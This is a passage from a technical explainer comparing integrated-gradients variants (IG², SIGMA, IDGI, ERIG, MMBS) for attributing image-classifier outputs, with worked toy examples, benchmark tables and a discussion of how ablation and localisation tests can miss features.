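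For ResNet-18 on photographs of pets, the score barely changed between ω = 0.4 (0.521) and ω = 0.5 (0.518), but fell to 0.363 at ω = 0.6. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the path becoming too similar to the straight line. That cannot be the whole reason, because the straight line itself scored higher, at 0.379.

The order does not help with text. On sentences from film reviews, classified by the language model DistilBERT, integrated gradients scored 0.272 and Spectral Integrated Gradients scored 0.223, and the gap closed only when ω was close to 1. Large patterns in a matrix of word embeddings do not necessarily correspond to the main content of a sentence.

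### IG²: a path that builds its own baseline

Zhuo and Ge start at the input and let the network determine both the path and the baseline. The user supplies a reference, which is an example of another class. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the current image and the reference through the network and record the activations of the second-to-last layer for each.
2. Compute how the distance between the two sets of activations depends on each pixel.
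3. Change the pixels by a small step that reduces this distance.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. The final image becomes the baseline.
5. Multiply each pixel's change at each step by the gradient of the explained output, and add up the products.

A pixel's credit is thus a sum of products of two gradients, one for the explained class and one for the distance to the reference. The pixel's colour is not itself a factor, so a black pixel gets credit if the search brightens it and this changes the output. A pixel that the search does not change gets zero. If the steps are small enough, the credits add up to F(x) minus the output at the new baseline, so completeness holds relative to an image that the user did not choose.

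In the dark-centre example, suppose the reference has an output of 0 and the method measures distance by the output. Starting from the input s = 1, c = 0.05, the search darkens the surround and brightens the centre at the same time until it reaches an output of 0 at s = 0.31, c = 1. As the steps get smaller, the credit approaches 0.39 for the surround and 0.56 for the centre, so both conditions for the output receive substantial credit.

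Zhuo and Ge show the same effect on handwritten digits. To explain why an image is a 1 and not a 7, IG² highlights the black area at the top left of the 1, where a 7 would have its bar. When they shift the digit, the highlighted area shifts with it.

IG² scored 0.805 on agreement with human annotations on ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, compared with 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.536 for integrated gradients. Zhuo and Ge used images of defects on silicon wafers to separate the effects of the baseline and the path.

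| Path and baseline | Agreement with annotations | Output as top pixels are added | Output as top pixels are removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line, IG² baseline | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG² path and baseline | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

The new baseline in IG² accounts for almost all of the gain in agreement with the annotations, while the path accounts for most of the gain when pixels are added. Much of the benefit of IG² therefore comes from replacing the black baseline rather than from avoiding the plateau.

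The result also depends on the reference. For photographs with a distracting second object, references from classes similar to the one being explained gave better agreement than references from unrelated classes (0.905 against 0.864). For objects on a plain background, references from unrelated classes gave better agreement (0.781 against 0.755). Zhuo and Ge recommend averaging over references from many classes when the data have no natural reference.

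### SIGMA: following the loss of confidence

IG² needs a reference and access to an internal layer. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGMA, which needs neither. At each step, the program makes two copies of the image, adds a random pattern of equal positive and negative changes to one, subtracts the same pattern from the other, and compares the model's confidence on the two. It then moves the image in the direction that lowers the confidence, and stops when the confidence falls below 1%. Henry and colleagues average the maps from seven such random paths.

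If z_k is the image after step k and g_k,i is the gradient for pixel i at that image, the credit is

SIGMA_i = Σ_k [F(z_{k−1}) − F(z_k)] × g_k,i / Σ_j g_k,j

Each step divides its drop in confidence among the pixels in proportion to their gradients. The formula does not use the distance a pixel moves, so the earlier limit does not apply and a black pixel can receive credit. The credits add up to the total drop in confidence because the shares at each step sum to 1.

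Dividing by the sum of the gradients can also produce very large credits with reversed signs when the gradients nearly cancel. In the dark-centre example, the gradients at the input are 0.95 for the surround and −1 for the centre, which sum to −0.05. If the output drops by 0.01 and the gradients stay about the same, the surround gets 0.01 × 0.95/(−0.05) = −0.19 and the centre gets 0.20. Each credit has the opposite sign to its gradient and is about twenty times the size of the drop. The formula as printed has no safeguard against this, and the completeness check does not detect it because the credits still sum to 0.01.

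The methods differ in how they treat a pixel that is as black as the original baseline:

| Method | Can the black pixel get credit? | What the credits add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Path-sampled integrated gradients | No | F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines |
| IDG, by its formula | No | The integral of (dF/dα)² |
| Guided IG | No | F(x) − F(x') |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Yes, unless its row or column is all black or the picture has a single pattern | F(x) − F(x') |
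| IG² | Yes, if the search moves it | F(x) minus the output at the new baseline |
| SIGMA | Yes | F(x) minus the output at the end of the search |

A "yes" means only that the formula allows credit.

### Tests by other researchers

Each of these methods did well in the paper that introduced it. Kim and colleagues also tested Guided IG and IG² against their own method on ImageNet photographs, using DiffID scores. Blur IG is an older method that moves from a heavily blurred copy of a photograph to the sharp original.

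| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

All four alternatives beat the straight line here, but some do worse than it on narrower sets of images. On pets, Guided IG scored below integrated gradients on two of the three networks. On flowers with ResNet-18, IG² scored 0.019, compared with 0.177 for integrated gradients. Spectral Integrated Gradients came first in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network.

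The lead of Spectral Integrated Gradients over Guided IG also depends on the baseline. In a smaller test with 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-18, Spectral Integrated Gradients scored 0.345 and Guided IG scored 0.254 with the default baseline of zeros. With the average colour as the baseline, Guided IG was slightly ahead, at 0.332 against 0.325. Changing the baseline this way raised the score of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.156 to 0.272, more than switching to the Guided IG path did.

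Henry and colleagues compared SIGMA with three of the older methods by revealing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring how quickly the model's confidence returned. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network. Higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Guided IG | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
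| IG² | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |
| SIGMA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Most of the differences are small, and the straight-line path did best on the vision transformer. IG² gave no meaningful maps on that model, which Henry and colleagues suspect is related to the internal layer it relies on. Like Kim and colleagues, they chose the references for IG² at random, which may partly explain its weak results.

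On lung scans, SIGMA scored higher than integrated gradients on the return of confidence, 0.76 to 0.72. But in 94% of scans, the brightest point of the integrated gradients map fell inside the nodule that radiologists had marked, compared with 58% for SIGMA.

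## Methods that drop the multiplication by distance

SIGMA can credit a black pixel because its formula doesn't include how far the pixel moves. Other methods also leave out that distance, but keep the straight path from the baseline to the input. The simplest skips the final multiplication by distance in integrated gradients and reports the average gradient along the path.

### The average gradient alone

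The average gradient is the change in output per unit of the feature, averaged over the path. Morasso and colleagues interpret it as a feature's overall impact on the target class. Captum, a PyTorch library, returns the average gradient when the option multiply_by_inputs is off.

Without the multiplication by distance, a feature at its baseline value can get a nonzero score. For example, in the dark-centre model F = s(1 − c), with a black baseline and a perfectly black centre (s = 1, c = 0), the slopes along the path are 1 for the surround and −α for the centre. These average 1 and −0.5, whereas integrated gradients gives the surround 1 and the centre 0. The −0.5 means that brightening the centre would lower the output.

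Dropping the multiplication doesn't remove noise from the plateau, because that noise is part of the average gradient. It also makes any gradient noise in a black background visible, because the small difference from the baseline no longer scales it down.

The average gradients do not satisfy completeness. In this example they sum to 0.5, although the output rises by 1. Their sum is the average rate at which the output would change if every feature increased by the same amount, but the features change by different amounts between the baseline and the input.

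Unlike the credits from integrated gradients, the average gradient also depends on each feature's units. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.9 per degree Celsius and by 0.7 per percentage point of humidity. Temperature ranks first, but if it is measured in Fahrenheit, the output rises by only 0.5 per degree and humidity ranks first.

In a linear model, the average gradient is the model's list of weights for every input, so two loan applicants with opposite results would get the same explanation. This is useful for checking whether a bank's model relies on age, but it doesn't show why the bank refused a particular applicant.

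### IDGI: dividing each step by squared gradients

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which the 2023 paper *IDGI* introduced, keeps completeness. At each step along the path, the program does the following:

1. Measure how much the output changes between this point and the next.
2. Compute the gradient at this point and square each feature's slope.
3. Divide the change in output among the features in proportion to the squares.

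With very small steps, the credit becomes

IDGI_i = ∫₀¹ (g_i² / Σ_j g_j²) × (dF/dα) dα

where g_i is the slope for feature i at path position α. The paper justifies the squares by splitting every step into two moves. One follows the gradient until the output has changed by the required amount. The other runs along a surface of equal output, so it changes nothing, and the paper calls its direction the noise direction. Suppose the slopes are 3 and 1, and a step moves feature 1 by 0.1 while feature 2 stays where it is.

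| Part of the step | Move of feature 1 | Move of feature 2 | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Along the surface of equal output | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Whole step | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Integrated gradients uses the whole step, while IDGI uses only the part of the step along the gradient. The credits that IDGI discards sum to zero, but they are not all noise. In this step, feature 2 does not change, so integrated gradients gives it no credit. IDGI gives it 0.03 because it discards the credit that would cancel that amount.

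This is how IDGI can credit a pixel at its baseline value. In the dark-centre example the squared slopes are 1 and α², and the output rises at a constant rate of 1. The credits are

surround: ∫₀¹ 1/(1 + α²) dα = arctan 1 = π/4 ≈ 0.785

centre: ∫₀¹ α²/(1 + α²) dα = 1 − π/4 ≈ 0.215

The black centre gets more than a fifth of the output, where integrated gradients gives it exactly 0.

IDGI also handles a flat output, because it divides each step's change in output among the features, and a step with no change adds no credit. In the earlier model F = min(1, 4w) + 5(u − v), the output changes only during the rise, where the squared slopes for w, u and v are 16, 25 and 25. So w gets 0.24, and u and v get 0.38 each. IDGI therefore gives u about 1.6 times as much credit as w, compared with five times under integrated gradients.

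### What IDGI gives up

A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero everywhere, so IDGI gives it no credit. But IDGI squares the slopes, which removes their signs. Let F = x₁ − x₂, with a baseline of zeros and the input (2, 1). Integrated gradients gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. IDGI gives 0.5 to each, although x₂ lowered the output. IDGI can give negative credit only if the output falls somewhere along the path.

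*IDGI* acknowledges that the method is not linear, meaning that the credits for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of their credits. At the input (1, 1), explaining 3x₁ and x₂ separately gives x₁ a credit of 3 and x₂ a credit of 1, but explaining 3x₁ + x₂ gives them 3.6 and 0.4. The paper considers this unimportant in practice because users explain complex networks and not sums of models. However, some users do explain sums, such as an ensemble that averages several networks, or the difference between two logits when they ask why a network chose "beetle" over "moth".

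The shares of credit that IDGI assigns also change with the features' units, because squaring a slope squares any conversion factor. Schut and colleagues note that nobody has proved new axioms for IDGI or the other modifications of integrated gradients they review.

A further cost is easy to overlook. The shares at each step add up to 1, so IDGI's credits sum to F(x) − F(x') however few steps the program takes. The completeness gap is always zero and cannot warn of a coarse calculation. The dark-centre example, with the gradient taken at the start of each step, gives these results:

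| Steps | Credit of surround | Credit of centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.190 | 1 |
| Exact | 0.785 | 0.215 | 1 |

Singhi and Kumari analyze the same problem geometrically. They show that the formula for the move along the gradient is a first-order Taylor approximation, which is accurate only when the output changes little per step relative to the size of the gradient. They confirm in experiments that IDGI is more sensitive to the number of steps than the method it modifies.

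### IDGI in tests

Replacing integrated gradients with IDGI raised the insertion score by 0.08 to 0.15 on eleven ImageNet classifiers, with a black baseline and 200 steps. On Inception-v3, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478. IDGI also improved Guided IG and Blur IG on every network. Singhi and Kumari repeated the work on ten of the networks and got mostly matching results, with anomalies in some models. They describe the IDGI maps as more patch-like and less likely to trace edges.

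Later results on how well the maps locate the object seem to conflict. In 2023 results, the probability that a pixel on the object outranks one off it was 0.65 to 0.71 with integrated gradients and 0.76 to 0.83 with IDGI. But when Myana and colleagues measured the overlap between maps and objects in 2026, IDGI scored below integrated gradients on all six ImageNet networks, for example 0.021 against 0.078 on ResNet101.

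This may be because the tests treat the size of the credits differently. The 2023 measure uses only the order of the pixels, whereas Myana and colleagues scaled each map to between 0 and 1, cut it at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged the overlaps. They observe that IDGI puts its credit into a few isolated, extremely large values. Squaring does this because a slope ten times as steep gets a hundred times the credit. Most of the object then falls below even the lowest threshold, although its pixels rank above the background.

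### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana and colleagues' own method, entropy-regularised integrated gradients (ERIG), aims to keep such spikes from dominating the map. It divides each step's change in output by the weights

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

This is the softmax function applied to the squared slopes. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight spreads across features. A small τ gives almost all the weight to the feature with the steepest slope, and a very large τ gives every feature the same share.

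The formula gives the highest-entropy, or most even, set of weights that sums to 1 and keeps the weighted average of the squared slopes above a chosen threshold. Myana and colleagues set τ directly instead of choosing the threshold. They tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3.

A small change to the input alters the map because the output changes by different amounts along the path and because the weights shift. The effect of the shifting weights has a proven upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. This favours a high temperature, but only up to a point, because equal weights, though perfectly stable, would not show which features matter.

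The tests compared ERIG with integrated gradients, IDGI, Guided IG, Blur IG and SmoothGrad on eleven networks, six for ImageNet photographs and five for pet photographs. The figures below are ERIG's average lead over the best of the other methods.

| Property | ImageNet | Pets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (adding or removing pixels by rank) | +0.44% | −0.40% | – |
| Localisation (overlap with the object) | 28% | 20% | about 24% |
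| Stability under small input changes | 55 times | 38 times | about 47 times |

On fidelity, ERIG and IDGI are practically level, though such scores depend only on the order of the pixels.

ERIG's lead in localisation is uneven across the six ImageNet networks. On DeiT3, its overlap with the object was 0.118 and the next best was 0.047. Without DeiT3, its average lead on ImageNet falls from 28% to about 14%. On the other five networks, SmoothGrad came closest to ERIG's overlap.

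The stability figure calls for more caution because two of the three measures behind it use the absolute change in the map. Multiplying every credit by 0.01 would improve both a hundredfold without changing how the map looks. The third measure divides the change by the map's magnitude, and by that measure ERIG's lead on the ImageNet networks is still large, averaging about 7 times. On one of the pet networks, a vision transformer, ERIG came last.

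Myana and colleagues also tried twelve baselines on two of the networks. Black, white and other constant colours gave similar fidelity and localisation, as one would hope from a method that doesn't multiply by the distance from the baseline. Other baselines had larger effects. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap on the transformer EVA-02 from 0.132 to 0.032 but hardly changed it on ResNet101. Even without the multiplication, the baseline determines the path and how much change in the output is divided among the features.

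### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The exponential of zero is 1, so ERIG never gives a feature a weight of zero. Let F = x₁, with a second feature x₂ that the model ignores, a baseline of zeros and τ = 3. At every step the squared slopes are 1 and 0, and the weight of x₂ is

1/(1 + e^(1/3)) ≈ 0.417

If x₁ rises from 0 to 1, x₁ gets a credit of 0.583 and the ignored x₂ gets 0.417. The next table compares this with the dark-centre example.

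| Method | Surround s | Black centre c | Sum of s and c | Ignored x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.785 | 0.215 | 1 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.555 | 0.445 | 1 | 0.417 |

ERIG gives nearly the same credit to a centre that can erase the whole output and to a feature with no effect at all.

The share of credit given to ignored features grows with their number. Ten of them get about 0.088 each, or 88% in total. The share also depends on the scale of the output. A single ignored feature gets 0.21 for F = 2x₁ but only about 0.0002 for F = 5x₁. Converting a logit to a probability, or rescaling the inputs, can therefore change how much credit irrelevant features get unless the user also adjusts τ.

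The problem may be milder in real networks than in these small models. Myana and colleagues found that ERIG's weights are closest to equal on the flat segments of the path, where there is little credit to distribute. Where the output changes quickly, the weights are about as concentrated as IDGI's.

They do not discuss the ignored feature directly, but two of their appendices are relevant to it. One reports a test with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds built from separate parts. The test counts a part as ignored if removing it changes the target's logit by less than 5%, then checks whether the map marks that part as important. A perfect score is 1.

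| Network | Integrated gradients | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.872 |
| VGG16 | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.978 |
| Vision transformer | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.924 |

ERIG does best on all three networks, so it does not usually make ignored parts stand out. But the test marks a part as important only if its share of the total credit exceeds a threshold, which the protocol sets between 1% and 50%. A small amount of credit spread over the whole picture can stay below that threshold, so the test doesn't show that ignored parts get no credit.

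The other appendix tests a variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of the slope. This improved the overlap with objects but reduced fidelity on every network, and on one vision transformer the insertion score fell from 0.693 to 0.412. The variant would give the ignored x₂ exactly 0 because its slope is 0. However, x₁ would still get only 0.583 of an output change of 1, so completeness would fail. If x₂ had a slope of even 0.001, it would get the full 0.417 again.

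Myana and colleagues call the ordinary ERIG map a "sensitivity map", meaning one that adds up the strength of each feature's influence regardless of direction. That description fits IDGI better, since IDGI gives no credit to a feature without influence, while ERIG gives it some.

### What the credit means without distance

Suppose a model computes the average temperature of two regions. Both were at 14°C in the reference period. One is still at 14°C and the other has warmed to 16°C, so the average has risen by 1°C. Integrated gradients gives 0 to the unchanged region and 1 to the warmer one. IDGI and ERIG give 0.5 to each, because the model is equally sensitive to both.

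Credits of 0.5 and 0.5 are wrong as an account of where the warming came from. IDGI and ERIG take the total from the comparison with the baseline but divide it according to the model's sensitivity, so the credits add up to the warming, but the reader can't tell from them which region warmed. The average gradient is also 0.5 for each region, but it has a clear meaning, because warming either region by one degree would raise the average temperature by half a degree.

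IDGI and ERIG divide the change in output from the baseline among the features, which also causes a problem in the Lorenz forecast. Near the centre of the attractor, that change would be small, so all three variables would again get low scores, even though the average gradient would stay large.

The average gradient is therefore the easiest of the three to interpret for someone who wants to know how strongly the model responds to each feature, as long as its units are stated. IDGI is more useful for ranking the pixels of an image, where its test results are good and the sign matters less. ERIG can also be used to rank pixels, but a positive credit from ERIG is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

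## What tests of attribution maps can detect

An ablation test checks an attribution map by replacing the features with the highest credit and measuring how far the output falls. Many researchers use the baseline value as the replacement. If that value is black, integrated gradients gives a black pixel no credit, and replacing the pixel with black doesn't change the output. The test therefore can't reveal that the map has missed an important black pixel.

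### When the baseline and the replacement match

In the dark-centre example, F(s, c) = s(1 − c), the output is 0.95 when the surround s is 1 and the centre c is 0.05. Replacing the centre with 0 (black) raises the output only to 1, but replacing it with 1 (white) lowers the output to 0. A researcher who tries only black would conclude that the centre hardly matters, which is consistent with the credit of −0.025 that integrated gradients gives the centre with a black baseline.

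A full deletion test replaces the features one after another in order of credit and averages the outputs, including the one for the unaltered input. A lower average is better. In this example, the surround ranks first in the map with a black baseline, and the centre ranks first in the map with a white one.

| Replacement value | Score of the black-baseline map (surround first) | Score of the white-baseline map (centre first) |
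|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.317 | 0.650 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| White (1) | 0.633 | 0.317 |

With black replacements, replacing the surround first gives outputs of 0.95, 0 and 0, and replacing the centre first gives 0.95, 1 and 0. Each map scores better when the replacement equals its own baseline. Mid-grey replacements give the two maps nearly the same score, which is reasonable for a model in which changing either pixel can reduce the output to 0.

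A test can validly replace pixels with the same value that the map used as its baseline. A map with a black baseline explains the difference from black, and blackening pixels tests that difference. But a good score on this test cannot show that black was a suitable baseline. Miglani and colleagues used zeros for both the baseline and the replaced pixels when they scored Left IG against the full IG map. Their comparison is fair because both maps have the same baseline, but it cannot detect important pixels that both maps miss.

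### The two-pixel check

Kapishnikov and colleagues put a number on their requirement that a feature get credit if setting it to 0 changes the output. If the output changes by Δy, the feature's credit must satisfy

credit_i ≥ ε × Δy

where ε is a small positive number.

They applied this check to their random two-pixel models, in which the score peaks when both pixels are 127. The plain gradient always fails the check because the slope at a peak is 0. Integrated gradients fails in the models where it gives one of the two pixels zero credit.

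Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that the sum of the two credits is still reliable, and they take this as a reason to rank regions instead of single pixels. But completeness guarantees the sum for the whole input, no matter how badly the method divides it. The check is therefore good evidence against trusting single pixels, but weaker evidence for trusting regions that cover only part of a picture.

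As with the black beetle, the check cannot detect missing credit for a black pixel. If the peak were at (0, 0) instead of (127, 127), both credits would be 0 with a black baseline, but Δy would be 0 too, so integrated gradients would pass. Also testing with the pixels set to 255 would reveal the missing credit.

### Changing the replacement value

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. One test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average value, and another replaced them with the same pixels from a blurred copy of the image. A random ranking served as a control. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

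Neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a replaced pixel showed, so another test in the article replaced a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines then performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise, probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle of the image, where the centre of mass of a random map also lies.

The article left open whether a noise baseline would do even better if noise replaced the pixels. Schut and colleagues answered this in July 2026. They combined five baselines with the same five replacements, using ResNet-50 and one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the deletion scores for integrated gradients, where lower is better.

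| Baseline of the map | Black replacement | White replacement | Average colour | Noise | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| White | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Average colour | 0.077 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| Noise | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| Blurred copy | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.039 | 0.071 |

The black and white maps follow the same pattern as in the dark-centre example. When the replacements are black, the black map scores 0.031 and the white map 0.089. When the replacements are white, the black map scores 0.080 and the white map 0.028. The baseline that matches the replacement has the best score, or ties for it, in every column except average colour, where noise scores best. Noise comes first or second in all five columns, so its good results do not depend only on matching the replacement.

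The choice of replacement can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Schut and colleagues ran the same experiment with their own method, MMBS, which moves random groups of pixels from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline and black replacements, MMBS scores 0.011 and integrated gradients 0.031, where lower is better. With the same baseline and white replacements, MMBS scores 0.183 and integrated gradients 0.080.

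### Deletion scores for MMBS and older methods

In their main comparison, Schut and colleagues used average-colour replacements and about 1,000 images for each of three networks. MMBS, integrated gradients and Guided IG all used the matching baseline of zeros. The first was a small network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
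|---|---|---|---|
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided IG with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| XRAI, black and white baselines | 0.377 | 0.158 | 0.388 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

MMBS has the best average on all three networks, though its lead over Guided IG with SmoothGrad is tiny on the vision transformer. It also takes far more computation. Each MMBS map used 1,024 random orders with eight gradients per order, while integrated gradients used 256 gradients in all. At the reported 0.23 seconds per order on ResNet-50, MMBS takes almost four minutes per photograph.

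Part of the lead may come from MMBS's resemblance to the test. In a deletion test, some pixels keep their original values while others have the replacement value. MMBS measures gradients on mixed images of this kind, whereas integrated gradients fades all the pixels together. Using the same kind of images as the test gives a method an advantage, whether or not those images are the right ones for explaining the model.

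XRAI does no better than a random order on ResNet-50, but it beat a random map in a test by Kapishnikov and colleagues that also used a ResNet-50 network. Their test starts from a blurred photograph, sharpens the highest-ranked areas first, and plots the network's score against the size of the compressed image file. XRAI scored 0.749, integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.515, and the random map scored 0.445, where higher is better.

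Using file size probably explains much of the disagreement. Scattered pixels from all over an object reveal more of it than a solid patch with the same number of pixels, so counting pixels favours grainy maps. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size to avoid penalising maps made of connected regions. Deletion scores count pixels, so they put XRAI at a disadvantage.

Blurring barely changes the middle of a large black beetle, so a test that blurs pixels can miss the same ones that integrated gradients misses with a blurred or black baseline.

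Another difficulty is that all these tests give the network unnatural images. It wasn't trained on photographs full of grey holes, so its output may fall because of the holes instead of the missing information. With a random order, the average output was 0.160 for ResNet-50 and 0.514 for the vision transformer. Some of this gap may reflect different confidence in the intact photographs, but it suggests that damage alone affects some networks much more than others. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that integrated gradients also uses unnatural images, so its users can't consistently object to ablation on these grounds alone.

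### Tests that know where the credit should go

A localisation test measures how much credit falls on the object. It leaves the image intact and so needs no replacement value, which means it can detect when a black beetle gets too little credit. But it assumes that the network used the beetle. Arras and colleagues mention image classifiers that label an empty green landscape as a herd of sheep. A map that correctly credited the grass would score poorly on a localisation test.

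Their own benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, reduces this uncertainty. Each of its computer-rendered scenes contains 3 to 10 objects, and the program that generates a question also records which object it concerns. The simpler part of the benchmark has 39,761 questions about single objects. The network answered 98.2% of them correctly, and the researchers scored maps only for correct answers. They used two scores:

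- Mass accuracy is the share of all credit that falls on the right object.
- Rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains, and gives the share of them that lie on the object.

Switching integrated gradients from a black to a grey baseline raised the mass score from 0.27 to 0.71 and the rank score from 0.27 to 0.53. For questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself, the mass score with the grey baseline was almost the same, at 0.70. This supports the assumption that the network relies mainly on the right object.

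The scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose the baseline and the way of combining colour channels that did best on these same questions. The grey baseline also does well partly because it matches the grey surface behind the objects, which probably helps integrated gradients reach 0.97 when credit on any object counts as correct.

A method can score high without that match. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers and needs no baseline image, reached 0.85 on the right object. Scoring integrated gradients separately for each of the eight object colours would show whether grey objects score much lower than the others. If they did, the grey baseline would be the likely cause.

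In photographs, changing the baseline may improve one score and leave another unchanged. When Kapishnikov and colleagues replaced the black baseline with four random ones, the ResNet-50 score in their sharpening test rose from 0.515 to 0.623, but the localisation score stayed at 0.71. Using black and white baselines together gave higher scores on both tests than the black baseline alone, at 0.575 and 0.73.

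### Why a plausible map can be wrong

People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the object they would have looked at, which can mislead them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with images of digits altered so that the top-left corner reveals the answer. It compares the expected gradients map, which highlights that corner, with the smoothed output of an edge detector, which traces the digit neatly without using the network. The edge detector's map looks more sensible, even though the network, which is more than 99% accurate, relies on the corner.

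A localisation test that used the digit's strokes as the right answer would lead to the same mistake. An ablation test could correct it, but only if it changed the corner's value. The corner of a 0 is black, so a researcher would have to brighten it, for example to 255, the value that marks a 9.

Edge detectors, which ignore the model, can also do well in numerical tests. When Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how accurately ResNet-50 classified partly sharpened photographs, the edge detector scored 0.552 and integrated gradients with a black baseline scored 0.527. On Inception, integrated gradients scored higher, at 0.576 to the edge detector's 0.514. A good score therefore means little unless the comparison includes maps that ignore the model.

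### What ranks miss

A deletion test uses only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. In the dark-centre example, the centre's attribution is −0.025 with a black baseline and 0.4625 when averaged over black and white baselines. Only the second map shows that the centre matters, but both rank the surround first, so a deletion test gives them the same score whatever value replaces the deleted pixels.

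Myana and colleagues likewise note that such scores do not detect noise that leaves the order unchanged. Mass accuracy does depend on the size of the credits, so a few extremely large values can dominate the result. Reporting both kinds of score shows whether a map has the right order but the wrong amounts.

Cui and Fan reject tests that alter features and tests that assume the model is perfect. They would judge a map by its attribution error, the difference between the attribution result and the quantity it is supposed to explain. If that quantity is the total change in output, the error is the completeness gap, which cannot be used to choose between the black and white baselines of the dark-centre example.

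### Retraining and random weights

To deal with unnatural images, Hooker and colleagues proposed replacing the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, training a new network on the altered images, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with these replacements, a loss of accuracy is better evidence that the original pixels contained information.

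We learn less about the original network from this test because a retrained network may substitute one feature for another, as in the particle-collision study. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a researcher might then wrongly conclude that a correct map is faulty. The replaced pixels can also reveal the correct label. If a perfect map leads the program to cut out a beetle, the new network may learn to recognise the beetle-shaped hole.

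Another test compares the maps of a trained network and one with random weights. Similar maps suggest that the method depends mainly on the picture, as an edge detector does. This test cannot find a neglected black pixel, because with a black baseline the pixel gets zero credit in both maps. It can also reject a correct map. The article on baselines describes digits with added noise whose brightness encodes the answer. It chose this example so that expected gradients gives similar maps for a random network and one with over 99% accuracy.

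The results of these tests conflict with those of CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues report that integrated gradients was among the best methods on their benchmark, although the retraining study found it no better than a random ranking. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, passed the random-weights test but put only 0.09 of its credit on the right object. Guided Backprop, a modified gradient method, put 0.58 of its credit on the right object but failed the random-weights test.

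Arras and colleagues attribute the tests' different results to the changes that the other tests make to the network or the images. Those changes may be part of the explanation, but the tests also measure different things. For example, a map can depend on the network's weights and still be too coarse to locate a small sphere.

### A practical check

To check whether a map has missed a feature, one can start by computing the map with several baselines, such as black, white, average colour and a few training images, and recording the model's output for each. A low output is not enough to decide which baseline to use. Schut and colleagues tested five baselines on a photograph of a toucan, and the model gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% for all five, yet the maps looked different. Any feature that gets almost no credit with one baseline and a lot with another, like the dark centre, is worth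 examining further.

The next step is to plot the output and the size of the gradient along each path, as Miglani and colleagues recommend, and to compare the full map with Left IG if there is a long plateau. If the output rises all the way to the input, as in the dark-centre example with a black baseline, saturation can't explain a feature's low credit, and the feature's closeness to the baseline is the more likely cause.

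The last step is to replace the suspect features with several values and run the model again, because the credits alone may not show whether the model relies on those features. Schut and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy both completeness and linearity. Such methods can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks, including detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

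For the dark-centre input, the replacements give:

| Value | Output with the centre replaced | Output with the surround replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

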